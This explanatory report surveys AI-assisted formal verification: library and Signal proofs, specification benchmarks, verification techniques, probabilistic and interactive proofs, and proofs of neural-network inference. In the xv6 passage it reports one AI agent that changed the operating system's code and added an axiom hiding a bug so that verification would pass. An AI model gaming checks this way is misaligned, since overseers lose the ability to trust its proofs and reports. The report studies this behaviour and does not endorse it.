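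Users do not always know which parts of verified software the proofs cover. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reported five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptographic code. Bhargavan replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), writing that developers have to be precise about formal guarantees and resist simplifying them for a wider audience. The company had begun revising its documentation to make the limits of those guarantees clearer.

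### Crash freedom for 123 libraries

The library proofs by Anthropic and Theorem are about compiled code, so they do not depend on the C compiler being correct. They cover 239 entry points, all of them fuzz harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source software. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. Each theorem rules out crashes on inputs under 64 MB. Fuzzing could never try more than a tiny fraction of these inputs, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits.

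The modelled RISC-V machine has a fixed amount of memory, and each program is statically linked, so its file contains all the library code it needs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a program with 600,000 lines of proof has about 18,000 instructions, an average of about 33 lines per instruction. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports a total of 180 million lines.

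OpenNET reports that, while attempting the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to change a library, the theorem applies only to the repaired version, so people still running the old one get no guarantee. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, and the specifications of targets it could not prove, so that others can check the finished proofs and attempt the missing ones.

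Crash freedom is a modest property. A decompression library that turned every file into the same blank page would satisfy it, unless the harness checked the output. Similarly, the broken C version of the network satisfies its bound by always returning 0. In a separate part of the project, Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the compressed format, which is a stronger property than crash freedom.

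Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases. The proof shows only that the interpreter follows the description, so the comparison also tests whether the description matches CPython.

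The proofs do not cover errors that come from multiple threads, faulty hardware or dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared libraries as it starts. Leip quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, whereas the proofs use RISC-V and musl. Many memory errors in C code would appear on either kind of machine, so the proofs are good evidence about the versions most people run. But they are not a guarantee, because compilers can treat the same code differently and some libraries contain special code for x86.

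### Signal's security properties

Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) aimed at a richer property. It proved properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that the messaging app Signal uses to encrypt messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. The proofs are about machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture used in most phones.

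An AI agent first wrote the specifications in Lean under human guidance. A team of other agents then searched for proofs without human help. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification, so an agent that could not prove a theorem could not substitute an easier one. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. To rely on these proofs, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and AArch64 semantics. The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), puts the proof at "over three million lines".

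The theorems cover the handshake, in which two people's devices agree on a secret key, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys as messages pass between them. They establish forward secrecy, meaning that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. They also establish post-compromise security, meaning that a conversation becomes private again some time after keys are stolen. The other properties proved are the secrecy of the handshake and authentication, which prevents an attacker from posing as a participant.

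The researchers used symbolic and computational models. A symbolic proof treats encryption as perfect, so an attacker can intercept and rearrange messages but cannot learn anything from an encrypted one without its key. A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any efficient algorithm, and it relies on stated assumptions about how hard the underlying cryptography is to break. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs apply to attackers with ordinary computers. The proof that the handshake stays secret from an attacker with a future quantum computer is symbolic, so it rests on the more idealized model.

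The theorems do not cover all of libsignal either. EconoTimes reports that the team verified a small command-line program, linked with the library, that sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages. This does not include group chats. The paper also excludes key generation, so a mistake that made keys predictable could let an attacker read messages without contradicting any of the theorems.

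To test whether the specifications could detect real errors, the team put two historical bugs back into test versions of the program. In both cases, it obtained a machine-checked proof that the altered program violated one of the symbolic security theorems. Such a proof is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the theorem, which might only mean that the agents were not good enough. But the team knew about both bugs beforehand, and two cases are little evidence of how many other errors the specifications would miss.

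### The cost before and after AI

Kleppmann argues that, for most systems, proofs about software used to cost more than the bugs they would have removed. In one project described in slides by Lean, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data. The work took 27 working days, compared with the slides' estimate of five to six months without AI, which makes it about four or five times faster. Claude repaired proofs and handled the routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies. The reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

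| Project | Property proved | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | C code does what its specification requires | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| Move borrow checker, 2026 | Correctness of the checker | 39,000 | 27 working days |
| 123 open-source libraries, 2026 | No crashes from 239 entry points | 180 million | A few weeks |
| Signal test program, 2026 | Secrecy and authentication | 6.5 million | Four weeks |

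The table exaggerates the change in some ways. Person-years measure labour, whereas the weeks given for the two largest projects measure elapsed time and leave out team size and the cost of running the models. Functional correctness for a whole kernel is also a much stronger property than crash freedom, and a proof is not better for being longer. Even allowing generously for these differences, proofs about existing software now take far less effort, though people still have to decide what to prove.

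### Naming the property

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), the programmer and researcher Alperen Keles proposes that people stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the system and the properties verified. When researchers called seL4 or CompCert verified, readers could assume that the theorems were substantial, because the work was hard and the researchers' reputations depended on it. Other experts reviewed these systems and built on them for years, and the systems still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, which is far more than experts can review.

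Keles also argues that formal verification is hard for people to check. A bug report describes a concrete failure that a developer can reproduce. The definitions and models behind a proof are harder to review, and a mistake in any of them can undermine a claim about every possible input. Keles thinks proving things about compiled code helps but leaves a large trusted base, because the descriptions of the processor and of Linux processes also need checking.

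The proposal about wording is easy to accept, because a user told that "Signal is verified" would expect something quite different from a user told that "one test program linked with Signal's library keeps messages secret under stated assumptions, apart from key generation." Keles credits both 2026 projects with stating their limits, so this practice has already begun to spread.

Review is indeed the difficult part, but the difficulty is easy to overstate. The Signal project's 26,000 trusted lines are only 0.4% of the length of its proofs, though they are three times the length of seL4's entire C code, and reviewers have to understand them. Much of that work does not have to be repeated. Leip points out that later proofs can reuse a processor model, so only the statements about each particular program are new. People can also test definitions by running them, as with the Python interpreter,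 or by reintroducing old bugs.

Reviewers have more to worry about when an AI system writes the model as well as the proof. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, report that researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a database that uses a protocol called Raft to keep copies of its data on several machines. Claude's model passed every check, but it was close to the one in the original Raft paper and had little to do with etcd's code. Models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for matching the real software. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a model mechanically, using a defined semantics. The two 2026 projects avoid this translation problem by starting from the compiled program.

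Whichever model a proof uses, the specification may not describe what users want. Someone verifying a queue shared by several threads must first decide whether it should keep items in order, whether it may run out of memory, and which operations other threads can interrupt. Keles thinks software gets harder to specify the closer it is to its users. A database has a fairly clear mathematical definition of correct behaviour, but much of what makes a user interface good depends on taste and changing demands.

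### Fixing real issues with checked proofs

Most software work starts from a vague request in ordinary language, so an AI system that proves its own code correct must also write the specification. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, measured how well a model does this. They used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues in Python projects. A model has to repair the code for each issue, and hidden tests check the repair. For each issue, they built a formal specification and a proof that a known repair satisfies it.

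One of the issues concerns matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs. It cut off part of a plot because it calculated the edges from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires every point to lie inside the frame and each side of the frame to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a frame that was far too large would pass.

Proving everything in a large project would be impractical, so the proofs cover only new or changed code. For each existing function that this code calls, the researchers add an axiom, an unproved statement of what the function does. They test the axioms on random inputs and ask AI auditors to find counterexamples. They also check that the original, faulty code violates the specification, and that small deliberate changes to the correct code usually make the proof fail.

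The results for Claude Opus 4.8 show how much the specification matters. About a quarter of the repairs that passed all the hidden tests were still wrong on some input. When the model received a correct formal specification, it resolved 95.1% of issues, up from 85.0%. When it had to write its own specification and verify its code against that, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed the researchers' audit. Most of the failed specifications constrained only part of the required behaviour, as the bound of 1,000 does for the broken C program.

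The rise to 95.1% is an upper estimate of the benefit in ordinary work. The AI agent that wrote the correct specifications could see the known repair and the hidden tests, which developers facing a new issue do not have.

The guarantee also has gaps. The verifiers work on a version of the repair written in another language or in specially annotated Python, so someone has to check that this version matches the project's code. For two of the three verification systems, an AI agent translates the verified program back into Python, and the researchers compare the translation with the real function on at least 100,000 generated inputs. They call this translation the weakest link in the guarantee. The claim that the repaired Python code is correct therefore rests partly on testing a sample of inputs.

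## Automatic verification and why domains differ in what can be proved

People or AI models had to find most of the proofs described so far. No single tool can replace that work by deciding, without help, whether any given program has any given safety property. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

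No program can take the code of any other program and always answer correctly whether that program's output stays at or below 1,000. If a program C could do this, a programmer could write a program D that runs C on D's own code and does the opposite of what C predicts. If C answers yes, D outputs 1,001, and if C answers no, D outputs 0. C is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. The same argument works for "never crashes", "never reveals the password" and any other property of behaviour.

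The theorems exclude only a tool that is sound, complete and certain to finish on every program. They still allow proofs that a particular program is safe. They also assume unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a tool could in principle examine them all, but even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, too many to check one by one. Practical tools therefore raise some false alarms, search only part of the possible behaviour, or accept only certain kinds of program.

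### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation gives up completeness. Instead of following individual runs, the tool computes a set for each variable that is certain to contain every value the variable can take. The simplest sets are intervals, and the rule for subtracting them is

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].

When one interval is subtracted from another, the lowest possible result is the smallest value in the first minus the largest in the second, and the highest is the largest value in the first minus the smallest in the second. The resulting interval contains every possible value, so the method is sound, but it can also contain impossible ones. If y is between 0 and 1, the rule gives [−1, 1] for y − y, although the true answer is always 0, because the interval records only the range of y and not that both occurrences have the same value.

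The same problem arises with the two-unit network. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] for both x − y and y − x. ReLU cuts each interval to [0, 1], and adding them gives [0, 2]. The tool has proved that the output never exceeds 2, but it raises an alarm both for the true claim that the output never exceeds 1 and for the false claim that it never exceeds 0.99. The user cannot tell from the alarms which claim is false. A more precise tool could treat x ≥ y and x ≤ y as separate cases. In each case one term is 0, so the tool obtains the correct bound of 1, but it has to analyse the network twice.

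Loops need another approximation. If a counter starts at 0 and rises by 1 on each pass, the tool computes [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2], and might never finish. So after a few passes it jumps to [0, ∞) and checks that this interval contains every value another pass could produce. The jump ensures the analysis ends, but it can cause more false alarms.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by designing the sets for one kind of program. Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris did this with Astrée, a tool for checking flight-control software, by including sets designed for the digital filters in that software. In 2003 Astrée analyzed the primary flight-control program of the Airbus A340, which has 132,000 lines of C. It proved that the program has no run-time errors, such as division by zero or arithmetic overflow, but did not address whether the program flies the aircraft well.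 The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC and raised no false alarms.

### Model checking

Bounded model checking examines every run of a program up to a fixed number of steps. The tool translates the program into a logical formula that is true only for inputs that cause an error within that limit, and passes it to an automatic solver. Any solution is a concrete failing input, so the tool raises no false alarms about the program as modelled. If the formula has no solution, the program has no error within the limit.

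For the C version of the network, with inputs from 0 to 1,000 and the subtraction repaired, the solver would find no input that takes the output above 1,000. For the bound of 990, it would find one of the 110 failing pairs among about a million. Both answers are conclusive because the program has no loop. Suppose a longer version loops over a list of pairs and stores each output in a block of memory that holds 1,000 numbers. Pass 1,001 writes past the end of the block, but a search limited to 1,000 passes misses the error. The result covers all runs only if the tool can also prove that the loop never runs longer than the limit.

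Nathan Chong and colleagues at Amazon Web Services reported in 2020 that they had used CBMC, a bounded model checker for C, to prove memory safety for about 170 functions in one of the company's core libraries. The proofs cover some inputs only up to a limited size.

Full model checking covers runs of any length. The tool starts from the initial states, follows every possible step, and stops when it finds no new states. This works only if the model is finite or has a special structure that lets the tool handle infinitely many states at once. Even finite models quickly become too large. Ten servers with ten states each have ten billion combined states, and every extra server multiplies the total by ten.

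Engineers usually keep the number of states down by checking a simplified design instead of the program itself. In 2015 Chris Newcombe and colleagues described how AWS did this with TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time. Checking a 939-line model of the database DynamoDB revealed three bugs. One had gone unnoticed in design reviews, code reviews and testing, and the shortest run that exposed it had 35 steps. The check covers only the design, so programmers can still introduce errors when they write the code.

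### Type systems

A type system proves one fixed kind of property every time a programmer compiles a program. The compiler gives each expression a type and checks each function against simple rules, using only the types of the functions it calls. This is fast even for very large programs. In exchange, programmers have to write in a style the rules can handle, and the compiler rejects some correct programs.

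Rust's type system prevents most memory errors by allowing only one part of a program at a time to modify a piece of data. The compiler does not work out the values of list indices, so it won't let a program hold references for modifying items i and j of the same list at once, even if i and j always differ. As astrangeattractor notes, researchers have formally verified these rules, but not the compiler that enforces them. Programmers can turn off some checks in blocks marked "unsafe".

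Google has written much of Android's new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Other security work may account for some of the drop, but the effect is still large for a property that programmers get without writing any proofs.

### Four tests for a domain

How much engineers can prove in a domain depends on whether they can write the property down, whether the model is accurate, whether the problem splits into parts, and how hard the computation is. If the problem is too large or too interconnected, they get no proof, but if the specification or model is wrong, they may get a valid proof that misleads them.

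A proof can treat each part of a system separately if the rest of the system depends only on a short statement of what that part does. Large programs are often hard to divide this way. According to astrangeattractor, limited data suggest that proof effort grows with the square of a program's length. If the 10,000 lines of seL4 took eight person-years, which is optimistic, the 40 million lines of Linux would take 128 million. This extrapolation is crude, but it shows how enormously the effort can grow when every part can affect many others. If Linux split perfectly into pieces the size of seL4, the total would be 32,000 person-years.

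| Domain | Can people write the property down? | Is the model accurate? | Does the problem split? | How hard is the computation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Usually, with agreed definitions | There is no physical system to match | Yes, into lemmas | Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking it is cheap |
| Chip design | Yes for arithmetic and much of the logic | Very accurate for logic, less so for heat and manufacturing faults | Into blocks, though the blocks interact | Feasible for blocks, rarely for whole chips |
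| Network protocols | Yes for secrecy and authentication | Good for messages, weaker for code and side channels | Partly, but sessions and versions interact | Feasible for small models, with no general method for unlimited sessions |
| Controllers of physical machines | Often, as limits on speed or distance | Approximate | Partly, but controller and machine affect each other | Hard for complicated motion |
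| Image recognition | Rarely, except for stability under small changes | Exact for the network, poor for the scenes it will see | Badly, because any pixel can affect any unit | Hard for large networks |
| Human behaviour | Very rarely | Poor | Badly, because people react to each other | Seldom the main obstacle |

Chip design is the most successful industrial example of automatic verification. A circuit that divides two double-precision numbers has about 10^38 possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test. In 2023 engineers reported proving such a circuit correct with 7.5 hours of computing, after dividing the problem into manageable parts. For complete chips, however, companies still rely heavily on simulation with random inputs.

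Network protocols also suit formal verification, because they are short and their security properties have mathematical definitions. Formal verification of a draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, helped researchers find an attack that let an adversary impersonate a client. The flaw could then be fixed before the standard was final. To find the attack, the researchers had to model how sessions interact, because an attacker can reuse messages from one session in another.

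For physical machines, the property to be proved is often simple, but an accurate model is hard to build. A car travelling at speed v and braking with constant deceleration a stops after v²/(2a) metres. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, it stops after 25 metres. A proof that the car can stop for an obstacle 30 metres away is correct for that model. On a wet road the deceleration might be only 4, which doubles the stopping distance to 50 metres, and the car hits the obstacle. An engineer can use the lower figure, or calculate the probability of a collision from a model of road conditions, but both approaches depend on measurements that a proof can't provide.

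Engineers can describe an image-recognition network exactly because they know every number in it, but nobody has a formula that separates all images of pedestrians from all other images. Engineers can instead specify that small changes to each pixel must not change the network's answer. Proving this is computationally hard for large networks, and a network that consistently mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow can still satisfy it.

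Other parts of machine learning have properties that people can state exactly. In speculative decoding, a small language model proposes text and a large one accepts or replaces it, which saves time. The method is exact if it produces any given text with the same probability as the large model alone. In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) used AI to write Lean proofs that eight published methods are exact, five of which had been described as exact without proof. The researchers also wrote proofs about methods that save memory by discarding part of what a language model has stored about a long text. But they had to run benchmarks to find out how well the model still answers questions afterwards.

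Human behaviour fails the first two tests. Proving that a message will mislead nobody would require a formal definition of "mislead" and an accurate model of every reader, and faster computers and better provers do not provide either.

### What cheap AI-written proofs have changed

Since 2025, AI has greatly reduced the labour of finding proofs. It has helped somewhat with dividing problems into parts and with building models of software. AI systems also draft specifications much better than before, but not yet reliably.

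*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gives whole lemmas to Claude Code, an ordinary coding tool with no special training in proof. *RAIN* (2026) describes an agent that writes Rocq proofs. It succeeded on more than 90% of its attempts in a software project published after the underlying model's release, so the model could not have memorized the proofs. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), the EasyProver system solved nearly everything in the existing benchmarks, and the researchers built a new set of tasks with 11,533 candidate specifications.

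The theorems of Turing and Rice still hold despite these results, and they apply to AI systems as they do to any other program. An AI prover may fail to prove a true claim or run out of time. But engineers need proofs about particular programs. The people who wrote most of these programs had some reason to think they would work, and AI systems are now good at turning such reasons into proofs.

### Splitting large problems and building models

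*Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can verify whole software repositories, suggests that size is still a problem. For a small blockchain program called piggybank, all eight combinations of model and settings proved the same 17 of 23 specifications. The other six were the only ones about the state or history of the chain as a whole. Bad luck or a small budget would probably have caused different agents to fail on different specifications.

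People also had to decide how to divide the work when agents verified xv6, a small operating system for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that the agents found invariants good enough to show that the system would not crash, but not to connect the raw contents of the disk with files and directories. The researchers set a boundary at the write-ahead log, which records each change before the system makes it, so that proofs above the boundary could treat every update as a single step and ignore crashes halfway through. On another task, an agent failed to notice a bug, changed the operating system's code and added an axiom that hid the bug.

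AI-written models of software have improved but still need supervision. *Specula* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents wrote TLA+ models that reproduced known bugs in five real systems. It also reports that agents often invent runs that the real program cannot have, oversimplify what happens when several processes run together, or copy a model from their training data, as happened with etcd. Specula repeatedly compares the model with the code and gives the agent every mismatch to correct. This works for software because anyone can run the program and see what it does. A model of road surfaces or human readers needs data from the world, which easier proofs do not provide.

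### How well AI models write specifications

A specification is faithful if it accepts exactly the inputs and outputs that the original request allows. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, counting from zero, the first 20 is at position 1. A specification that only requires the returned position to contain 20 would also accept position 3, so a program that returned 3 could pass verification. A specification that requires every number to be larger than the one before would be too strict, because it excludes this valid list.

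The researchers asked AI agents to write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. They made the specifications executable and ran them on the official tests and on inputs contestants designed to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, while the figures for other leading models ranged from 51.1% to 57.8%. The agents often failed on problems for which they could write correct code.

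Special training helps a great deal. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) paired each logical specification with a version that a computer can run, and rewarded a model when the runnable version gave the right verdict on test cases. With four attempts per problem, a 27-billion-parameter model improved from solving 14.3% of the problems to 84.3%, ahead of all the leading general models they tested. Proofs confirmed that the two versions of a specification agreed, but both versions could still be wrong in the same way. When experts reviewed 300 problems that AI had formalized for the project, they found errors in 21, including nine where both versions contained the same misunderstanding.

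An earlier test, reported in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that the best model of late 2025 wrote acceptable Rocq specifications for 28% of 164 simple problems. To pass, a specification needed an AI-written proof that it accepted each correct example, but the same prover succeeded on only 30% of specifications written by human experts. The prover may therefore have caused much of the failure.

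Contest problems are also unusually favourable, because they state the valid inputs and the required output in full. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) asked models to write TLA+ specifications from descriptions of whole systems, and the strongest model was correct 16% of the time. This rose to 26% when the model was given the names to use, so some failures were only naming mismatches. Ma and colleagues studied AI-written specifications for real issues in Python projects. The specifications usually described the functions they covered well enough, and less than 4% let a buggy version of a covered function pass. However, 42.5% left out functions that the repair needed to cover.

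Existing code can also mislead a model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models the requirements for contest problems and 903 faulty C programs, without mentioning the faults. Each model's specifications were confirmed as faithful for only about a quarter of the programs. The verifier accepted 33 to 83 of the faulty programs, depending on the model, and in over half of these cases the specification had copied the program's mistake. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes, and some specifications were too complicated for their tests to classify, so the true success rate may be higher.

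Beginners may not notice when a specified property is trivially true. A newsletter article from March 2026, *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, examines an AI-written model of a system that may import data if the data is signed or if a policy allows unsigned imports. The property to check was that the system refuses unsigned data when the policy forbids it. This follows from the definition, so checking it could not reveal a design error. The article suggests that experts get more useful properties from the same LLMs, and warns that its findings may soon be out of date.

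Even a substantial specification can be wrong in a way that proofs cannot reveal. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI-written code for FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. One routine packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the method. Every proof succeeded, and the code passed the published tests for that version, but the tests for the larger versions exposed the error.

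### Checking the specifications

Running a specification on examples is one of the best available checks, but it needs examples with trustworthy answers. Asking another AI model to judge whether the specification matches the request is easier but less reliable. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, such a judge missed 26% of the faults that testing found.

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) improved on a single judge by hiding the request from the model that reads the specification. That model describes the specification in plain English, and a second model compares the description with the request. In one example, the request is to remove the first item of a list, but the specification removes the last. A reader who expects the first item to be removed could easily overlook the wrong index. The plain description makes the mismatch obvious. The method's balanced accuracy,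 which averages the share of faithful specifications accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected, was 88% to 93% across four formal languages, compared with 80% to 84% for a single judge. The strongest judge the researchers tried scored 91% to 95% in a single step and gained little from a variant of the method.

These checks make it more likely that a specification is faithful, but they cannot prove it. As Ma and colleagues point out, no formal guarantee can connect a specification to an intention that exists only in ordinary language.

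## Proofs with a chance of error or an unproved assumption

Even when a specification is right, a complete proof may take too much work, or nobody may know how to find one. Mathematicians and engineers then sometimes use a randomized check, which may accept a false claim, but only with a probability they can bound in advance. They also use conditional proofs, which are ordinary deductive proofs that assume an unproved statement.

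### The Miller–Rabin test

Encryption software often needs prime numbers hundreds of digits long. Checking that a number is prime by trying every possible divisor would take far too long, so programs use a test that Gary Miller devised in 1976 and Michael Rabin randomized in 1980.

The test works with remainders after division by n, the odd number being tested. If n is prime, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 for any base a from 1 to n − 1, and the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and n − 1. The program writes n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, where d is odd, picks a random base a, computes aᵈ, and squares the result s − 1 times. If n is prime, either aᵈ leaves remainder 1, or aᵈ or one of the later squares leaves remainder n − 1. If neither happens, n is composite.

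For n = 91, the program only has to compute a⁴⁵ modulo 91, since 90 = 2 × 45. With base 2 the remainder is 57, so 91 is composite (it is 7 × 13). With base 9 the remainder is 1, so 91 passes. It passes with 18 of the 90 bases.

For any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the possible bases let it pass a round of the Miller–Rabin primality test. It therefore passes k rounds, each with a fresh random base, with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a trillion for 20 rounds. This holds for every odd composite number because only the bases are chosen at random. The bound can fail if the program always uses the same bases. For example, 3,215,031,751 passes with bases 2, 3, 5 and 7, but it is composite (151 × 751 × 28,351).

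Failing one round of a probabilistic primality test proves that a number is composite, with the base used in that round as a certificate anyone can check, but passing any number of rounds does not prove that it is prime.

### What one in a trillion refers to

4⁻ᵏ is the probability that a composite number passes. People often mistake it for the probability that a number is composite given that it has passed, which also depends on how the number was chosen.

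Suppose a program picks random odd numbers of 1,024 bits, or about 308 digits. Roughly one in 355 is prime. If every composite number had a 1/4 chance of passing one round, about 88 composites would pass for each prime, and a number that passed would be composite 99% of the time. After 20 rounds, the chance that a number that passed them all is composite would be about one in 3 billion. But if an attacker sends the program only composite numbers, every number that passes is composite, however many rounds the program runs.

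The test errs much less often on random numbers than this calculation suggests, because most composite numbers have very few misleading bases. *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test* (Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance, 1993) studies a program that tries random odd numbers until one passes. For 600-bit numbers and a single round, the program returns a composite number with probability at most 2⁻⁷⁵, which is less than one in 10²². A follow-up paper, *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test*, proves that for random odd numbers of any length, this probability is at most 4⁻ᵗ after t rounds. The common misreading therefore gives a true bound here, but only because of a separate proof about random numbers, which software cannot rely on when it receives a number from a stranger.

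### Whether a probabilistic proof gives knowledge

Mathematicians do not accept 20 rounds of Miller–Rabin as a proof that a number is prime. In *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997), the philosopher Don Fallis argued that they have no good epistemic reason to refuse, meaning no good reason connected with finding out what is true. He looked for something valuable that accepted deductive proofs have and probabilistic ones lack. Certainty does not qualify, because long deductive proofs often contain mistakes. Even the rate of one flawed argument in a thousand that Ord and colleagues assumed is a billion times the one-in-a-trillion figure for 20 rounds of Miller–Rabin.

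Kenny Easwaran replied in 2009 that deductive proofs are transferable, meaning that an expert can become convinced just by working through the written steps, without trusting the author. Someone who wanted 91 to look prime could publish the 18 bases for which it passes the test. Every calculation would be correct, but readers would have to take the author's word that the bases were random. Jeffrey Jackson answered that randomized arguments are also transferable under any suitable definition. In 2011 Fallis agreed that mathematicians' shared goals matter, but argued that transferability does not explain why they completely reject probabilistic proofs.

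Easwaran found a real difference, but it matters little when a reader can choose new bases and repeat the test in a second. Readers of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis also have to run a program instead of working through the steps. The remaining difference is that a correct kernel never accepts a false theorem, whereas a correct Miller–Rabin program occasionally accepts a composite number. For someone choosing an encryption key, a one-in-a-trillion chance of error is well below the chance of a bug in the program. A mathematician who wants to use the result in later proofs may reasonably want more assurance, because every theorem built on it would be subject to the same doubt.

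### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a computer called the verifier tests a claim from a more powerful computer, the prover, by sending it random challenges and checking the answers. Many of these proofs use the sumcheck protocol, which lets the verifier check the sum of a huge number of terms without adding them up.

For example, the two-unit network outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0 at the four corners of the input square, and these add up to 2. The polynomial h(x, y) = x + y − 2xy has the same values at those corners. The prover and verifier calculate with remainders after division by a large prime p, and the prover claims that the sum is 2.

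1. The prover sends the polynomial q₁(z) = h(z, 0) + h(z, 1), which here simplifies to the constant 1. The verifier checks that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = 2 and sends a random number r₁.
2. The prover sends q₂(z) = h(r₁, z). The verifier checks that q₂(0) + q₂(1) = q₁(r₁) and picks a random number r₂.
3. The verifier computes h(r₁, r₂) and checks that it equals q₂(r₂).

A prover who claimed that the sum was 3 would have to send a different line in the first step, such as 1 + z. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so unless r₁ is that point, the prover has to defend another false claim in the second step. The verifier catches the false claim at the end unless one of the two random numbers falls where the correct and false lines meet, which has a probability of at most 2/p. If p is about 2⁶¹, this probability is less than one in 10¹⁸.

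The protocol saves no work on a sum of four terms, but a sum of a billion terms needs only 30 rounds. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes how provers for neural networks chain sumchecks together, working back from the output layer to the input. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains two further techniques that complete the method. The first is a commitment, a short fingerprint of the network's weights. After sending it, the prover cannot change the weights, but can later prove facts about them without revealing them all. The second is a lookup argument, which handles functions that are awkward to write as polynomials. It proves that every input–output pair the network used appears in a table of valid pairs.

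A recording of an interactive proof should not convince anyone else, because the prover and verifier could have agreed on the challenges beforehand. This is a practical case of Easwaran's objection. Cryptographers avoid this problem by computing each challenge from the prover's earlier messages with a hash function, which scrambles data unpredictably. This produces a file that anyone can check, and the proof is called succinct if the file is short and quick to check. The guarantee then depends on assumptions about the hash function. It also holds only against provers with limited computing power, because a prover with unlimited power could try different messages until a favourable challenge came up.

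### Proofs of what a neural network computed

A company that sells access to a large AI model could secretly run a cheaper one. Customers cannot rerun the calculation if the weights are secret, but a succinct proof can show them that the model with a particular fingerprint produced a particular output from their input.

Such a proof shows where an output came from, but not that it is right or safe. For the two-unit network, it could establish that the inputs 0.7 and 0.2 gave 0.5. If a wrong weight made the network output 0.6, a proof of 0.6 would be just as valid. The customer also needs to know which model the fingerprint belongs to, so the verifier in *NanoZK* (2026) compares the fingerprint with the model's announced identity. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured work with a version of the model with numbers rounded to fit the proof system, so their proofs are about that version.

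The proofs are most useful together with other evidence about the model. Sanjaya and colleagues give the example of a model that someone has verified to be fair in some formally defined sense. That guarantee doesn't help customers if the company runs a different model, and a proof of inference rules out such a substitution.

Checking these proofs usually takes seconds or less, but producing them takes a lot of computation. According to *Jolt Atlas* (2026), producing a general-purpose succinct proof takes 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as running the program. Methods designed for neural networks need much less. The figures below come from *DiFR* (2025) for the general-purpose compiler, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) for zkLLM, Sanjaya and colleagues for zkGPT, and Xia and colleagues for the last two systems. A token is a word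 or part of a word.

| Proof system | Model | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose compiler for machine learning | LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | About 2,646 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 148 seconds for 64 tokens |
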